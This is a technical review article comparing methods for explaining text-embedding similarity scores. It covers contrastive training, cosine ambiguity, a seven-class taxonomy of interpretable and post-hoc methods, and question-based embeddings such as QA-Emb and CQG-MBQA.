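# Interpretable text embeddings and explanations of text similarity: a classification and comparison of methods

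## What does a text similarity score measure, and why does it need explaining?

A text embedding is a fixed-length vector, usually of hundreds or thousands of numbers, that a neural network called an encoder computes to represent a text. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that match a query in meaning even when the two share few words. Embeddings are also used to group and classify texts. To compare two texts, a program computes a single number from their embeddings, called the similarity score. A higher score moves a document up the search results, but the score doesn't show why the document matched the query.

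*Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Moeller and colleagues, 2025) surveys the young field of methods for explaining similarity scores and describes it as underexplored. Some methods build embeddings that a person can read, and others explain a model after it has been trained. Following two sentences through an encoder shows why these methods are needed.

### From two sentences to one number

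*Similar, but why?* (Opitz, Michail and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a software toolkit for explaining similarity with the sentences "The kitten drinks milk" and "A cat slurps something". The encoder splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of transformer layers (the kind of network behind most current language models) then updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens in the same sentence. The resulting vectors are contextual, so "drinks" would get a different vector in a sentence about a man in a bar. At this stage each sentence is still a list of vectors, one per token, so longer sentences have longer lists.

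Pooling turns the list into a single vector. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of doing it: keeping the output of a special first token, taking the largest value in each coordinate, and averaging all the token vectors. They made averaging the default. Practice still varies. *SciTBERT* (2026), which presents a family of models for scientific text, averages, while *Yalda-Embedding* (2026), which presents a Persian search model, keeps only the final vector of the last token. Either way each text ends as one vector. Call the two vectors u and v. The score is usually their dot product,

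u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ,

or their cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, and then dot product and cosine are the same number, somewhere between −1 and 1. (For such vectors 1 − cos(u, v) is exactly half the squared distance between them, so ranking by cosine and ranking by distance give the same order.)

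Each sentence's vector is computed without reference to the other sentence, and the two vectors are compared only in the last formula. This saves time. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences with a network that takes both sentences in together requires about 50 million runs, which Reimers and Gurevych put at 65 hours on 2019 hardware. Computing 10,000 separate embeddings took about 5 seconds. Separate vectors were less accurate on one hard test, a set of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. On a topic absent from training, the scores of the smaller separate-vector model had a rank correlation with human ratings of about 0.51, against 0.57 for the network that took both arguments in together. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to that network's ability to compare two texts word by word, which is no longer possible once each text has been reduced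 to a vector.

### How training makes the score

A pretrained language model does not produce a useful similarity score by itself. When Reimers and Gurevych averaged the token vectors of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, the cosines had a mean correlation of 0.55 with human ratings over seven test sets. Averaging vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every context, raised the correlation to 0.61. Further training on labelled sentence pairs raised BERT's correlation to 0.75, so any connection between angle and meaning comes largely from this later training.

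Most current encoders get it through contrastive training. Each training example holds a text, a partner that ought to match it, and some negatives, texts that ought not to. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, took as partners sentences where one follows from the other, and as negatives sentences that contradict each other. *Yalda-Embedding* pairs a search query with a matching document and uses the other documents in the same training batch as negatives. For each text the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

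loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ],

where s⁺ is the score with the true partner, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives, and τ is a small constant called the temperature (0.05 in *Yalda-Embedding*, 0.01 in *SciTBERT*).

Suppose the partner scores 0.8 and a single negative scores 0.6. At a temperature of 0.05, the fraction in brackets is 0.98, so training can raise it only slightly. Scores of 0.5 and 0.3 would give the same fraction, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Whether a cosine of 0.8 is high or low therefore depends on the scores the same encoder gives other candidates.

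What the score measures depends on the text pairs used in training. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) warns that large batches and narrow subject areas are likely to contain false negatives, which are matching texts that training treats as non-matching and pushes apart.

### Why the coordinates explain nothing

Although the dot product is a sum over coordinates, listing its largest terms fails to explain a score. Suppose two texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6, all of it from the first coordinate. An analyst who had noticed that the first coordinate tends to be large for texts about animals might conclude that the two texts match because both mention animals.

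Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). The score is still 0.6, but the first coordinate now contributes −0.1 and the second 0.7. At other angles, the first coordinate can contribute anything from −0.2 to 0.8. No rotation is more correct than the others. The contrastive loss depends on the embeddings only through their scores, so rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the loss, and the loss doesn't favour axes that a person could name.

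Rotating the embeddings does not change their cosine similarities, but *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a worse case, in which the cosine itself is arbitrary. It studies regularised linear models of the kind that recommender systems use. Such a model learns a vector for every user and every item, predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, and adds a penalty (the regularisation) that discourages large values. If the penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by 3 and dividing the matching coordinate of every user vector by 3 changes neither the predictions nor the penalty, but it does change the cosines between items. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0. Multiplying their first coordinate by 3 moves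 them to (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have cosine 0.8.

In the full-rank version of the model, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and three reasonable scalings of the same trained model gave very different similarities between items. Penalising each matrix separately prevents this rescaling and makes the cosines unique, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique values are the best ones.

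The derivation covers only linear models, so it may not carry over to text encoders, though the paper predicts, without proving it, that deep networks have similar or larger problems. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), a single-author preprint, accepts the result but argues that the ambiguity disappears when vectors are scaled to length 1 during training, as they usually are in contrastive training, because stretching a coordinate would change the lengths. The proof has a gap, since some stretches preserve every length if all the vectors lie at 45 degrees to the axes, but the vectors of thousands of real texts are unlikely to line up like that. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because they already contain the arbitrary stretch.

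Both papers suggest training on the cosine directly, so this objection mostly does not apply to encoders like those in *SciTBERT* and *Yalda-Embedding*. Bouhsine also claims that such scores "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but that does not follow. The argument shows that training determines the cosines, not that they measure meaning. It also does not solve the rotation problem, because a sphere has no preferred axes.

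### Two inputs instead of one

Most explanation methods in language processing were developed for classification. A spam filter, for example, classifies one message at a time, and the usual explanation gives each word in the message an importance value. Opitz and colleagues note that the existing software libraries all assume a single input like this. A similarity score compares two texts, so the importance of a word in one text depends on the other. In "The kitten drinks milk", the word "milk" may be the only one that matters when the sentence is compared with one about dairy prices, but it may lower the score when the other sentence is about a cat asleep on a sofa.

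Separate importance values for each text cannot in general reproduce a dot product, which is a sum of products of one number from each text's embedding. A single product shows why. Suppose two texts each affirm or deny a claim, coded as +1 or −1, and the score is the product of the two codes, so it is 1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. The scores for the two cases of agreement (both affirm, both deny) add up to 2, and the scores for the two cases of disagreement add up to −2. If each score were a value for the first text plus a value for the second, both totals would be sums of the same four values, one for each stance of each text, and would therefore have to be equal.

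If an encoder pools by averaging, the dot product of two pooled vectors, before any scaling to length 1, equals the average of the dot products between every token of one text and every token of the other. The kitten and cat example has 16 such pairs, assuming one token per word. Two passages of 200 tokens have 40,000, too many to read. The token pairs also don't correspond cleanly to word pairs, because the contextual vector at "milk" already contains some information from "kitten" and "drinks".

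### What counts as similar

In everyday use, "similar" covers several relations between texts, which the sentence "The court dismissed the appeal" can illustrate. "The judges threw out the appeal" is a paraphrase of it, with the same content in other words. "The court dismissed the complaint" is semantically similar, which means it is close in meaning but not equivalent. "The appellant's lawyer asked for more time" is related because it belongs to the same sort of situation, but its meaning is quite different. The original sentence is relevant to the query "Did the appeal succeed?" because it answers the question, although the two are not paraphrases. "The court allowed the appeal" is very closely related to the original but reports the opposite outcome.

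An encoder combines all of these into one number, and its training pairs determine how much each one counts. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, even though relevance is not. *Yalda-Embedding* handles this by adding a fixed instruction before queries but not documents, so the same text gets a different vector depending on its role.

People judge similarity and relatedness differently. In a pilot study for their toolkit, Opitz and colleagues converted sentence pairs into graphs of who does what to whom, measured where the graphs differed, and correlated the differences with human ratings from two established datasets. Differences in negation and in named people or places correlated with lower similarity ratings, but much less with lower relatedness ratings. Shared concepts mattered for both. The graphs come from an automatic parser that makes errors, so the finer contrasts deserve some caution.

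*Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) measures the mismatch between the relation a user wants and the one a similarity score reflects. The study used citations to sort 1.6 million scientific papers into broad and narrower research communities, then looked at each paper's ten nearest neighbours under four current embedding models. Between 45 and 52 percent of the neighbours belonged to the same broad community, but only 15 to 21 percent belonged to the same narrower one. Some drop is inevitable because the narrower communities are smaller, and the authors acknowledge that the partition is their own choice. Even so, someone looking for work on the same specific problem would often get work that shares only the general subject.

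Negation provides a starker example. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that the SONAR sentence encoder gives a cosine of 0.96 for two long sentences about grant funding that differ by two words. Negating one of them raises the cosine to 0.98. The score alone doesn't show that the sentences disagree, though this is only one pair and one encoder.

### What a reason for a match must do

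Explaining similarity scores is important in legal search. Developers now build embedding models specially for law, as *Mecellem Models* (2026) does for Turkish. Suppose a lawyer looks for earlier decisions to support an appeal, and the system returns one with a high score. That decision may address the same legal question, it may only share a court, a statute and several paragraphs of standard wording, or it may address the same question but decide it the other way. The lawyer has to know which before citing it. Opitz and colleagues name law and medicine as fields where explanations are especially important, and point to the "right to explanation" in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. That article concerns decisions about individuals, so it would cover a list of search results at most when such a decision rests on the list.

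An explanation of a similarity score can be convincing but wrong. Suppose the system highlights "dismissed" in the query and in the decision it found, but the encoder based the score mainly on the name of the court. The highlighting is plausible, which means that it convinces people, but it lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. The 2020 opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* argues that the two must be distinguished. In its example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this situation.

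The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Asking people whether an explanation looks right can therefore measure only plausibility. Faithfulness needs separate tests, and the paper treats it as a matter of degree because any explanation simplifies. The paper says that models described by their designers as inherently interpretable also need to be tested for faithfulness, since that description is a claim that has to be checked.

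Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one score, such as the match between one query and one decision. A dataset-level explanation describes a regularity over many pairs. For example, Opitz and colleagues used a search model and a large collection of queries with matching passages to estimate how much each word in the passages contributed to the scores. They found that 97.6 percent of the contributions from stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") lay within 0.05 of zero, while those from content words ranged from −0.46 to 1.70. Such a finding could help a law firm choose a search system, but it is much less useful to a lawyer reading one decision, where the outcome may depend on a single "not".

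## How are the methods classified?

In their November 2025 survey, Opitz and colleagues divide the methods into two groups. Inherently interpretable embeddings have a structure that lets a person see how a similarity score arises, while post-hoc explanations use a separate method to explain a finished model's scores.

### Seven classes

The survey sorts inherently interpretable embeddings into four classes. Space-shaping methods give chosen parts of an embedding a stated meaning. The toolkit that Opitz and colleagues released in 2026 includes a space-shaping method that reserves blocks of coordinates for aspects of a text, such as negation.

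Sparse representations are long vectors in which almost every entry is zero and each nonzero entry stands for something a person can look up. The oldest example is a list of word counts, with one entry for each word in a vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 30,000 words, the list for "The court dismissed the appeal" has only four nonzero entries.

Structured objects represent a text as something other than a plain list of numbers, usually a graph. For example, the toolkit's pilot study uses graphs of who does what to whom.

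Set-based embeddings represent each text with several vectors instead of pooling them into one. In late interaction, for example, each token has its own vector, and the similarity score comes from matches between tokens, such as "kitten" with "cat".

The other three classes are post-hoc. Interaction attribution divides a trained model's similarity score among pairs of input parts, one from each text. For the kitten and cat sentences, it would produce a four-by-four table showing each word pair's positive or negative contribution.

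A global explanation describes how a model behaves across many texts. For example, a researcher might test whether an encoder's embeddings record the tense of a sentence by training a probe, a small model that predicts a property of a text from its embedding.

Surrogate modelling fits a simpler model to an opaque model's outputs and interprets the simpler model instead. For example, an analyst could predict an encoder's similarity scores from the number of words, names and negations that two texts share, then examine the weight on each count.

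The first version of the survey, which Opitz and colleagues released in February 2025 as a "primer", had only three classes: space-shaping, set-based and attribution. The November version, with Sebastian Padó as a fifth author, added sparse representations, structured objects, global explanation and surrogate modelling. It also compares how researchers evaluate the methods. The post-hoc side changed most. Its only class in February, attribution, dealt with individual scores, while the new global explanation class covers questions about an encoder's general behaviour, such as whether it ignores negation.

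The new classes overlap, however, because surrogate modelling is a technique and global explanation is a scope, so a method can belong to both. *Techniques for Interpretable ML*, an overview of machine learning in general, divides post-hoc explanations into global and local ones. Interaction attribution is local, but a surrogate can be either. The software library ELI5 builds local surrogates for text classifiers: it removes words from a document, records the classifier's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple model that holds only for texts close to the original. A surrogate fitted to a whole collection would also be a global explanation. Attributions also become a global explanation when researchers average them over a collection, as Opitz and colleagues did for stop words.

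### Practical criteria

The choice of method also depends on constraints that apply across the classes. The February version compares methods by whether they need training, how well they fit a reference model (the opaque model that a method imitates or explains) and the resources they require. It also notes that attribution needs gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, and that computing them requires access to the model's weights. The table applies these criteria to the seven classes. Its entries describe typical cases, and most classes have exceptions.

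| Class | Training | Relation to a reference model's scores | Work for each pair | Access to a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space-shaping | Usually | New scores, though training can keep them close | One dot product | None, or outputs to imitate |
| Sparse representations | None for word counts, otherwise yes | New scores | A sum over shared active entries | Usually none |
| Structured objects | None beyond an existing parser | New scores | A comparison of two graphs | None |
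| Set-based embeddings | Usually, though some methods reuse existing token vectors | New scores | One comparison per token pair | None, or token vectors |
| Interaction attribution | Usually none | Explains the existing score | Many runs of the model | Usually weights and gradients |
| Global explanation | None, or a small probe | Leaves the scores unchanged | None once the study is complete | Embeddings or scores |
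| Surrogate modelling | Fitting the surrogate | Approximates the scores | Little for a global surrogate, many model runs for a local one | Outputs only |

Fit to a reference model matters to an organisation that already relies on one. A law firm that has spent months testing its search system, for example, may want explanations without changes to its rankings. Attribution doesn't change the rankings, but a new interpretable embedding does unless it is trained to keep its scores close to the old ones.

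The methods also differ in when the computation happens. A firm can compute readable embeddings for a million decisions once and store them, so each later comparison takes little compute. Attribution requires a new computation for every pair, so it is better suited to the few results that a user opens than to the million that the system ranks.

Some methods cannot be used without access to the model's weights. Companies that sell embeddings through an online interface usually return a vector for each text but don't share the weights, so their customers cannot compute gradients. Customers can still delete words and measure how the similarity score changes. To measure the interaction between "kitten" and "cat", a customer takes the similarity score for the full sentences, subtracts the score without "kitten" and the score without "cat", and adds back the score without either. Measuring all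 16 word pairs in the kitten and cat sentences takes only ten embeddings, one for each full sentence and one for each sentence with a single word missing. However, deletion produces ungrammatical sentences such as "The drinks milk", on which the encoder may behave oddly.

Deleting one word from each text misses effects that involve larger groups of words. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute, because there are more than a million ways to keep or delete 20 words. According to *SPEX*, which explains the outputs of large language models, earlier interaction methods can handle only about 20 input parts. *SPEX* handles about 1,000 by relying on the fact that few interactions tend to matter. Embedding models make the problem easier because they encode the two texts separately. For two sentences of ten words each, the model only has to encode 1,024 versions of each sentence. The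 million scores are then dot products between these embeddings, which take little compute.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The division between readable models and explanations of opaque ones comes from machine learning in general, where researchers also dispute which to use. The best-known argument for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that reproduced a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the opaque original. Any less accurate explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, a user can't tell whether a particular case is among the other 10 percent.

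One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin objects that the simple model need not use the same information as COMPAS. If COMPAS depends on age in a way that the simple model can't express, and age is correlated with race in the data, the simple model may give weight to race even if COMPAS does not use it.

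Rudin also denies that opaque models have to be more accurate. She points to a list of three short rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS. People can also correct a model that they can read. Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that their readable model of pneumonia risk gave patients with asthma a lower probability of death. More of these patients had survived because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The developers could find the asthma term in the model and remove it.

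*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the criticism that post-hoc methods do not reliably capture how a model reaches its predictions, and adds that they often require a lot of computation.

The claim that a perfect explanation would make the model redundant holds for surrogates, but not for every explanation of a single score. With average pooling and no scaling, a table of the dot products for every token pair accounts exactly for one score, but nobody could use it to score a third text. The table is incomplete because it does not explain how the encoder produced the token vectors.

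A second reply is that people often need to understand a system that already exists. A tutorial on explanation methods from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, calls this the most common case and adds that the person asking may not have access to the model's internal structure. If a litigant wants to know why a search system missed a precedent, a different system that would have found it doesn't explain the miss. Rudin's advice is more useful to people still deciding what to build.

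It is less clear whether text models can follow that advice without losing accuracy. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as age and number of offences, and a text does not come divided into such features. De Santis et al. (2025), in *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis*, report a classifier that reaches its decisions through readable concepts and matches the accuracy of opaque models. This supports Rudin, but classification is easier to divide into a few concepts than open-ended similarity is. *LDIR* (2025) presents a readable embedding with about 500 dimensions, intended to be more expressive than earlier embeddings made of yes/no answers while keeping some of their interpretability. This aim assumes that there is still a trade-off between expressiveness and interpretability.

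In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) write that the two camps differ over how to ensure that explanations are faithful, and that both approaches have limitations. They look for alternatives to both, such as designing models so that faithfulness is easy to measure. This emphasis seems right for text similarity, because the two camps are hard to distinguish in some cases.

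### Sparse autoencoders on a finished model

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild dense vectors from a few active features of a large dictionary. It could be classified as a post-hoc method, because researchers train it on a finished encoder's vectors without changing the encoder, or as an inherently interpretable representation, because it produces a sparse vector whose entries a person can describe.

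Park, Kim and Ko, in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, use the same concepts to explain an existing search model and to build a new search system. They split the model's dense embeddings into concepts, generate a description of each in ordinary language, and use the concepts to explain the scores that the model computes from the embeddings of queries and documents. The new system indexes documents by these concepts, much as older search engines index them by words, and computes its scores from the concepts instead of the dense embeddings.

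The two scores can differ. Suppose one text activates only a feature for appeals and the other only a feature for lawsuits, each with strength 1. Suppose also that the dictionary represents these features by directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5. The rebuilt dense vectors then have a score of 0.5, but a system that multiplies the strengths of matching features gives the pair a score of 0, because the texts share no features. An explanation of the dense score would have to include the overlap between the two features and any part of the original vectors that the autoencoder did not rebuild.

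A distinction that RBC Borealis draws between simplified copies of a model also settles this case. A copy used only to explain the original is unreliable to the extent that their results differ, but a copy that replaces the original no longer has to match it. The class therefore depends on whether the score users receive comes from the readable features, not on when the autoencoder was trained.

By this rule, *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) describes a post-hoc method, since it explains an existing sentence vector by splitting token vectors into features and averaging them. The method needs the token vectors, which an interface that returns one vector per text does not supply. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* is harder to classify because it also steers a finished encoder's embeddings by strengthening or weakening a chosen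 feature. If a search system ranked documents with the steered embeddings, the autoencoder would help determine the score, but the last step would still be a comparison of dense vectors.

### Named dimensions predicted from an opaque embedding

Embeddings made of yes/no answers seem to belong clearly on the readable side. *LDIR* traces them to Benara and colleagues (2024), who had language models answer a list of questions about each text and used the answers as coordinates. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the dot product of two texts' embeddings is the number of questions answered yes for both texts.

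*Interpretability in ML*, a summary of the field on an online forum, describes the researcher Zachary Lipton's proposal to test whether a model is transparent by asking if a person can follow every step of its computation. A person can follow these embeddings only from the answers onwards, because they can count shared answers but can't trace how the language model got each answer from the words of a text.

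Asking a language model thousands of questions about every text takes a lot of compute. A more efficient design trains a small predictor for each question to estimate the answer from an ordinary dense embedding. Such a predictor is a probe, which is a post-hoc tool, but the method's classification again depends on how it uses the probe's output. Changing an answer from yes to no alters the similarity score only if the score is computed from the answers. If the score still comes from the dense embedding, the answers only describe that embedding. De Santis et al. use interventions of this sort to evaluate their classifier, and report that its explanations respond to them better than those of existing models.

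Such an intervention shows that the score depends on a coordinate, but not that the coordinate measures what its name suggests. A predictor for "Does the text mention a court?", meant to detect courts of law, might answer yes for a report on a tennis match. The score would still be computed from the named coordinates as designed, but an explanation based on their names would be false.

This problem is greater in *LDIR*, where each coordinate measures how related a text is to one fixed anchor text by comparing their embeddings from an existing encoder. A lawyer could see that the query and the decision are both close to an anchor about dismissed appeals. But each coordinate is itself a similarity score from an opaque model, so the lawyer would not know whether the encoder had responded to the dismissal or only to the standard wording around it.

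## Can each number in an embedding be given a stated meaning?

Each number in an embedding has a stated meaning if it records the answer to a yes/no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the questions are whether a text mentions a court, describes an injury, says that an appeal failed, and reports a decision. The embedding of "The court dismissed the appeal" is then (1, 0, 1, 1), and that of "The court allowed the appeal" is (1, 0, 0, 1). The two texts share two yes answers, so their dot product is 2. Their vectors have lengths √3 and √2, so their cosine similarity is 2/√6, or about 0.82.

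The same calculation works for any two lists of answers:

cosine = shared yes answers / √(yes answers for text 1 × yes answers for text 2).

A reader can trace the whole score to the four questions. The questions about the court and the decision contribute 0.41 each. The question about the failed appeal lowers the cosine from 1, because it lengthens one vector without adding a shared yes. The injury question has no effect because both answers are no. But four questions are too few to distinguish many court decisions, so a useful embedding needs a much longer list.

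### Predicting brain activity from answers

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of representation QA-Emb and develops it mainly for neuroscience. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories while functional MRI recorded activity at about 100,000 points in each brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 yes/no questions, and two smaller language models answered them about the ten words before each moment of a story. A linear model then learned a weight for each question at each point in the brain and predicted the activity there by adding the weights of the questions answered yes.

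On two stories kept out of training, QA-Emb's predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded activity. That is low, but it is only 7 percent below the result for the best of the opaque LLaMA language models and slightly above the result for BERT. Benara and colleagues also report a 26 percent improvement over Eng1000, an older readable representation made of 985 word co-occurrence statistics, but the averages in one of their tables (0.114 against 0.097) give an improvement of about 18 percent.

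A selection procedure also cut the list to 29 questions, which still outperformed all 985 statistics for one participant (0.122 against 0.118). A neuroscientist can read 29 questions and see where in the brain each one has a high weight. The weights for a question about physical settings were high in areas already known to respond to places, and the pattern of weights for "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" resembled the known language network.

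Predicting brain responses from the answers tolerates more errors than explaining a similarity score does. To save computation, Benara and colleagues trained a single network to predict all 674 answers at once. It disagreed with the original answers 11.5 percent of the time, yet the brain predictions were almost as good (0.111 against 0.114). Each prediction draws on many questions and many overlapping passages, so individual errors tend to cancel out. But when a lawyer wants to know why one decision matched one query, the explanation may depend on an answer that is wrong.

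QA-Emb's results were weaker on search. With 2,000 questions, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct document) was 0.45 on a sample of 4,000 queries. BM25, a standard formula that scores shared words and gives rare words more weight, reached 0.77. Combining BM25 with QA-Emb's answers raised that to 0.80.

### Writing questions that separate similar texts

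Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) designed CQG-MBQA to produce embeddings for general use rather than for one experiment. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, they argue that a language model shown a few example texts tends to write generic questions, many of which would be answered "yes" for almost any text. CQG-MBQA tries to avoid this by also showing the model texts that a question should exclude.

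It begins by sorting 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters according to their embeddings from AnglE, an opaque encoder. For each cluster, GPT-4o-mini receives six texts from inside it, 18 from the three nearest clusters and 18 from elsewhere, and writes ten questions that should be answered yes for the six and no for the other 36. In the paper's toy example, one group contains whales and dolphins and another contains sharks and rays. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is yes for both groups, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes, but a question about navigating and hunting by echolocation distinguishes the whales and dolphins from the rest.

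The language model doesn't always follow the instruction, so the method then filters the questions. GPT-4o-mini answers each question for five texts from the cluster and five from outside it. A question's quality score is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside, so four yes answers inside and one outside give 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The method keeps up to four of the best questions per cluster and drops near-duplicates, which leaves 9,614 questions.

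Sun and colleagues estimated in 2024 that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 yes/no questions about the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a standard search collection, would cost $244,551. They therefore predict the answers from each text's AnglE embedding, which reduced the cost to about $41. Each question has its own small network, trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers for about 1,000 texts, and a predicted probability above 0.5 counts as a yes.

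The table compares the result with older opaque encoders and other readable representations. The similarity column gives the average rank correlation with human ratings over seven datasets. The search column measures how well the first ten results place relevant documents near the top, and the clustering column measures agreement with known categories. All figures are multiplied by 100. (The search averages leave out one collection of news articles, so that they are comparable with the averages in later papers.)

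| Representation | Numbers per text | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE, opaque | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, opaque | 1,536 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| SimCSE (supervised), opaque | 768 | 79.9 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| Contrastive questions | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Questions written from examples | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Counts of word pieces | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |

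The contrastive questions clearly outperform questions written from examples with one of the QA-Emb prompts and answered by the same kind of model. Sun and colleagues describe the quality as comparable to many opaque models, which is fair for similarity ratings. AnglE is the most informative comparison because the answers come from its embeddings. Turning those embeddings into answers loses about 8 points on similarity and nearly half of the search score. BM25, which uses no neural network, beats the questions at search with a score of 43.2. One likely reason for the weak search results is that a cluster holds about 1,400 texts on average. Questions written to separate clusters may do little to separate two texts in the same cluster, which search often requires.

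### Are the answers right?

On texts not used in training, the answer model's answers matched GPT-4o-mini's 96 percent of the time. However, 88 percent of GPT-4o-mini's answers were no, so a model that always answered no would match 88 percent of the time. Only 74 percent of the answer model's yes answers matched GPT-4o-mini's.

An explanation depends on the lower figure, 74 percent, because only yes answers add to the dot product. If errors in two texts were independent, both answers would be right for about 55 percent of the shared yes answers (0.74 × 0.74). Errors probably coincide more often in similar texts, which would bring the figure closer to 74 percent, but two wrong answers would also more often produce a false reason for a match.

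These figures measure agreement with a language model, which also makes mistakes. Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 datasets, each with its own yes/no question. Accuracy was fairly high on average but close to chance for "Is the input about math research?" The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, and the models answered yes for most of them. Their answers depended on something broader than whether a text was about math research, probably whether it contained numbers and notation.

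How the answers are computed matters. In QA-Emb's original form, a language model receives both the text and the question. The answer model of Sun and colleagues receives only the text's AnglE embedding. If that embedding barely distinguishes a successful appeal from a failed one, a network trained to answer "Did the appeal succeed?" may rely instead on features that usually accompany success. Neither design shows which words led to the answer.

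Even so, a reader can check the answers against the text, but can't do this with the coordinates of a dense embedding such as AnglE's, which have no stated meaning. Sun and colleagues give the example of two medical papers, one on cocoa and cognitive function in elderly people and the other on dark chocolate and blood pressure. Their model answers yes for the first paper and no for the second when asked whether the research aims at "understanding or treating neurological conditions". A doctor might dispute the yes on the grounds that normal ageing is not a neurological condition.

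### How many answers must a reader check?

Checking is only practical if the list is short. Sun and colleagues call its length the cognitive load, which is the number of questions whose answer is yes for both texts. The two court sentences have a load of 2. The average load across the similarity datasets was 449 for the contrastive questions and 1,467 for the questions written from examples. Counts of word pieces had a load of only 6, because two sentences seldom share many words.

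Few people would read 449 questions to understand why two sentences match. A higher threshold for yes or a smaller set of questions would shorten the list, but both reduce quality. Quality levels off at around 3,000 questions, so those beyond that add reading but little accuracy. The load measure also understates the work because it leaves out every question on which the two texts differ. In the court example, it leaves out the question about the failed appeal, the only one that revealed the disagreement.

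Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, shorten the list by grouping specific questions under general ones. They divide the same 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice more. At each level they generate contrastive questions as Sun and colleagues did, so the questions go from general for the broad clusters at the top to specific for the narrow ones at the bottom.

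To give each question a parent on the level above, GPT-4o-mini then turns the questions into statements, and a model trained to recognise entailment (whether one statement follows from another) picks the parent most likely to follow from the specific question. The similarity score still comes from the specific answers, but the reader sees the parent questions instead. If 40 shared yes answers have 15 different parents, the reader sees 15 general questions. This reduces the load without reducing performance, because the embedding stays the same.

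A parent question doesn't always follow from the specific question it replaces. For many pairs of levels, the entailment model judged that the general statement followed in a little over two thirds of cases, so in up to a third the replacement may claim something that the specific answer doesn't support. In one example, the query "what level is blood pressure too low" is paired with a passage that answers it. One question they share is whether the information has a clinical or educational context. Its parent is "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?", which doesn't follow, because a history lesson is educational but need not discuss either. The example also includes a question about accepted blood pressure thresholds, but the model answers yes to it only for the passage, so it isn't shared. The general questions shown to the reader mention understanding, skills and anatomy,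 but not blood pressure, which is the obvious reason the two texts match.

The level of detail matters more for some tasks than for others. These are the scores at a threshold of 0.5:

| Level | Clusters | Questions | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 | 32.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
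| Single clustering, for comparison | 5,000 | 16,419 | 79.3 | 30.9 | 38.2 |

Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best compromise because the fourth greatly increases the load for a small gain. That holds for similarity ratings, where the gain is half a point, but in search the fourth level adds more than four points, so a firm that wanted to find specific precedents would have reason to keep the longer list. When the researchers compared equal numbers of questions at a strict threshold, general questions did better than specific ones, because the answers to a small random set of specific questions are "no" for most texts.

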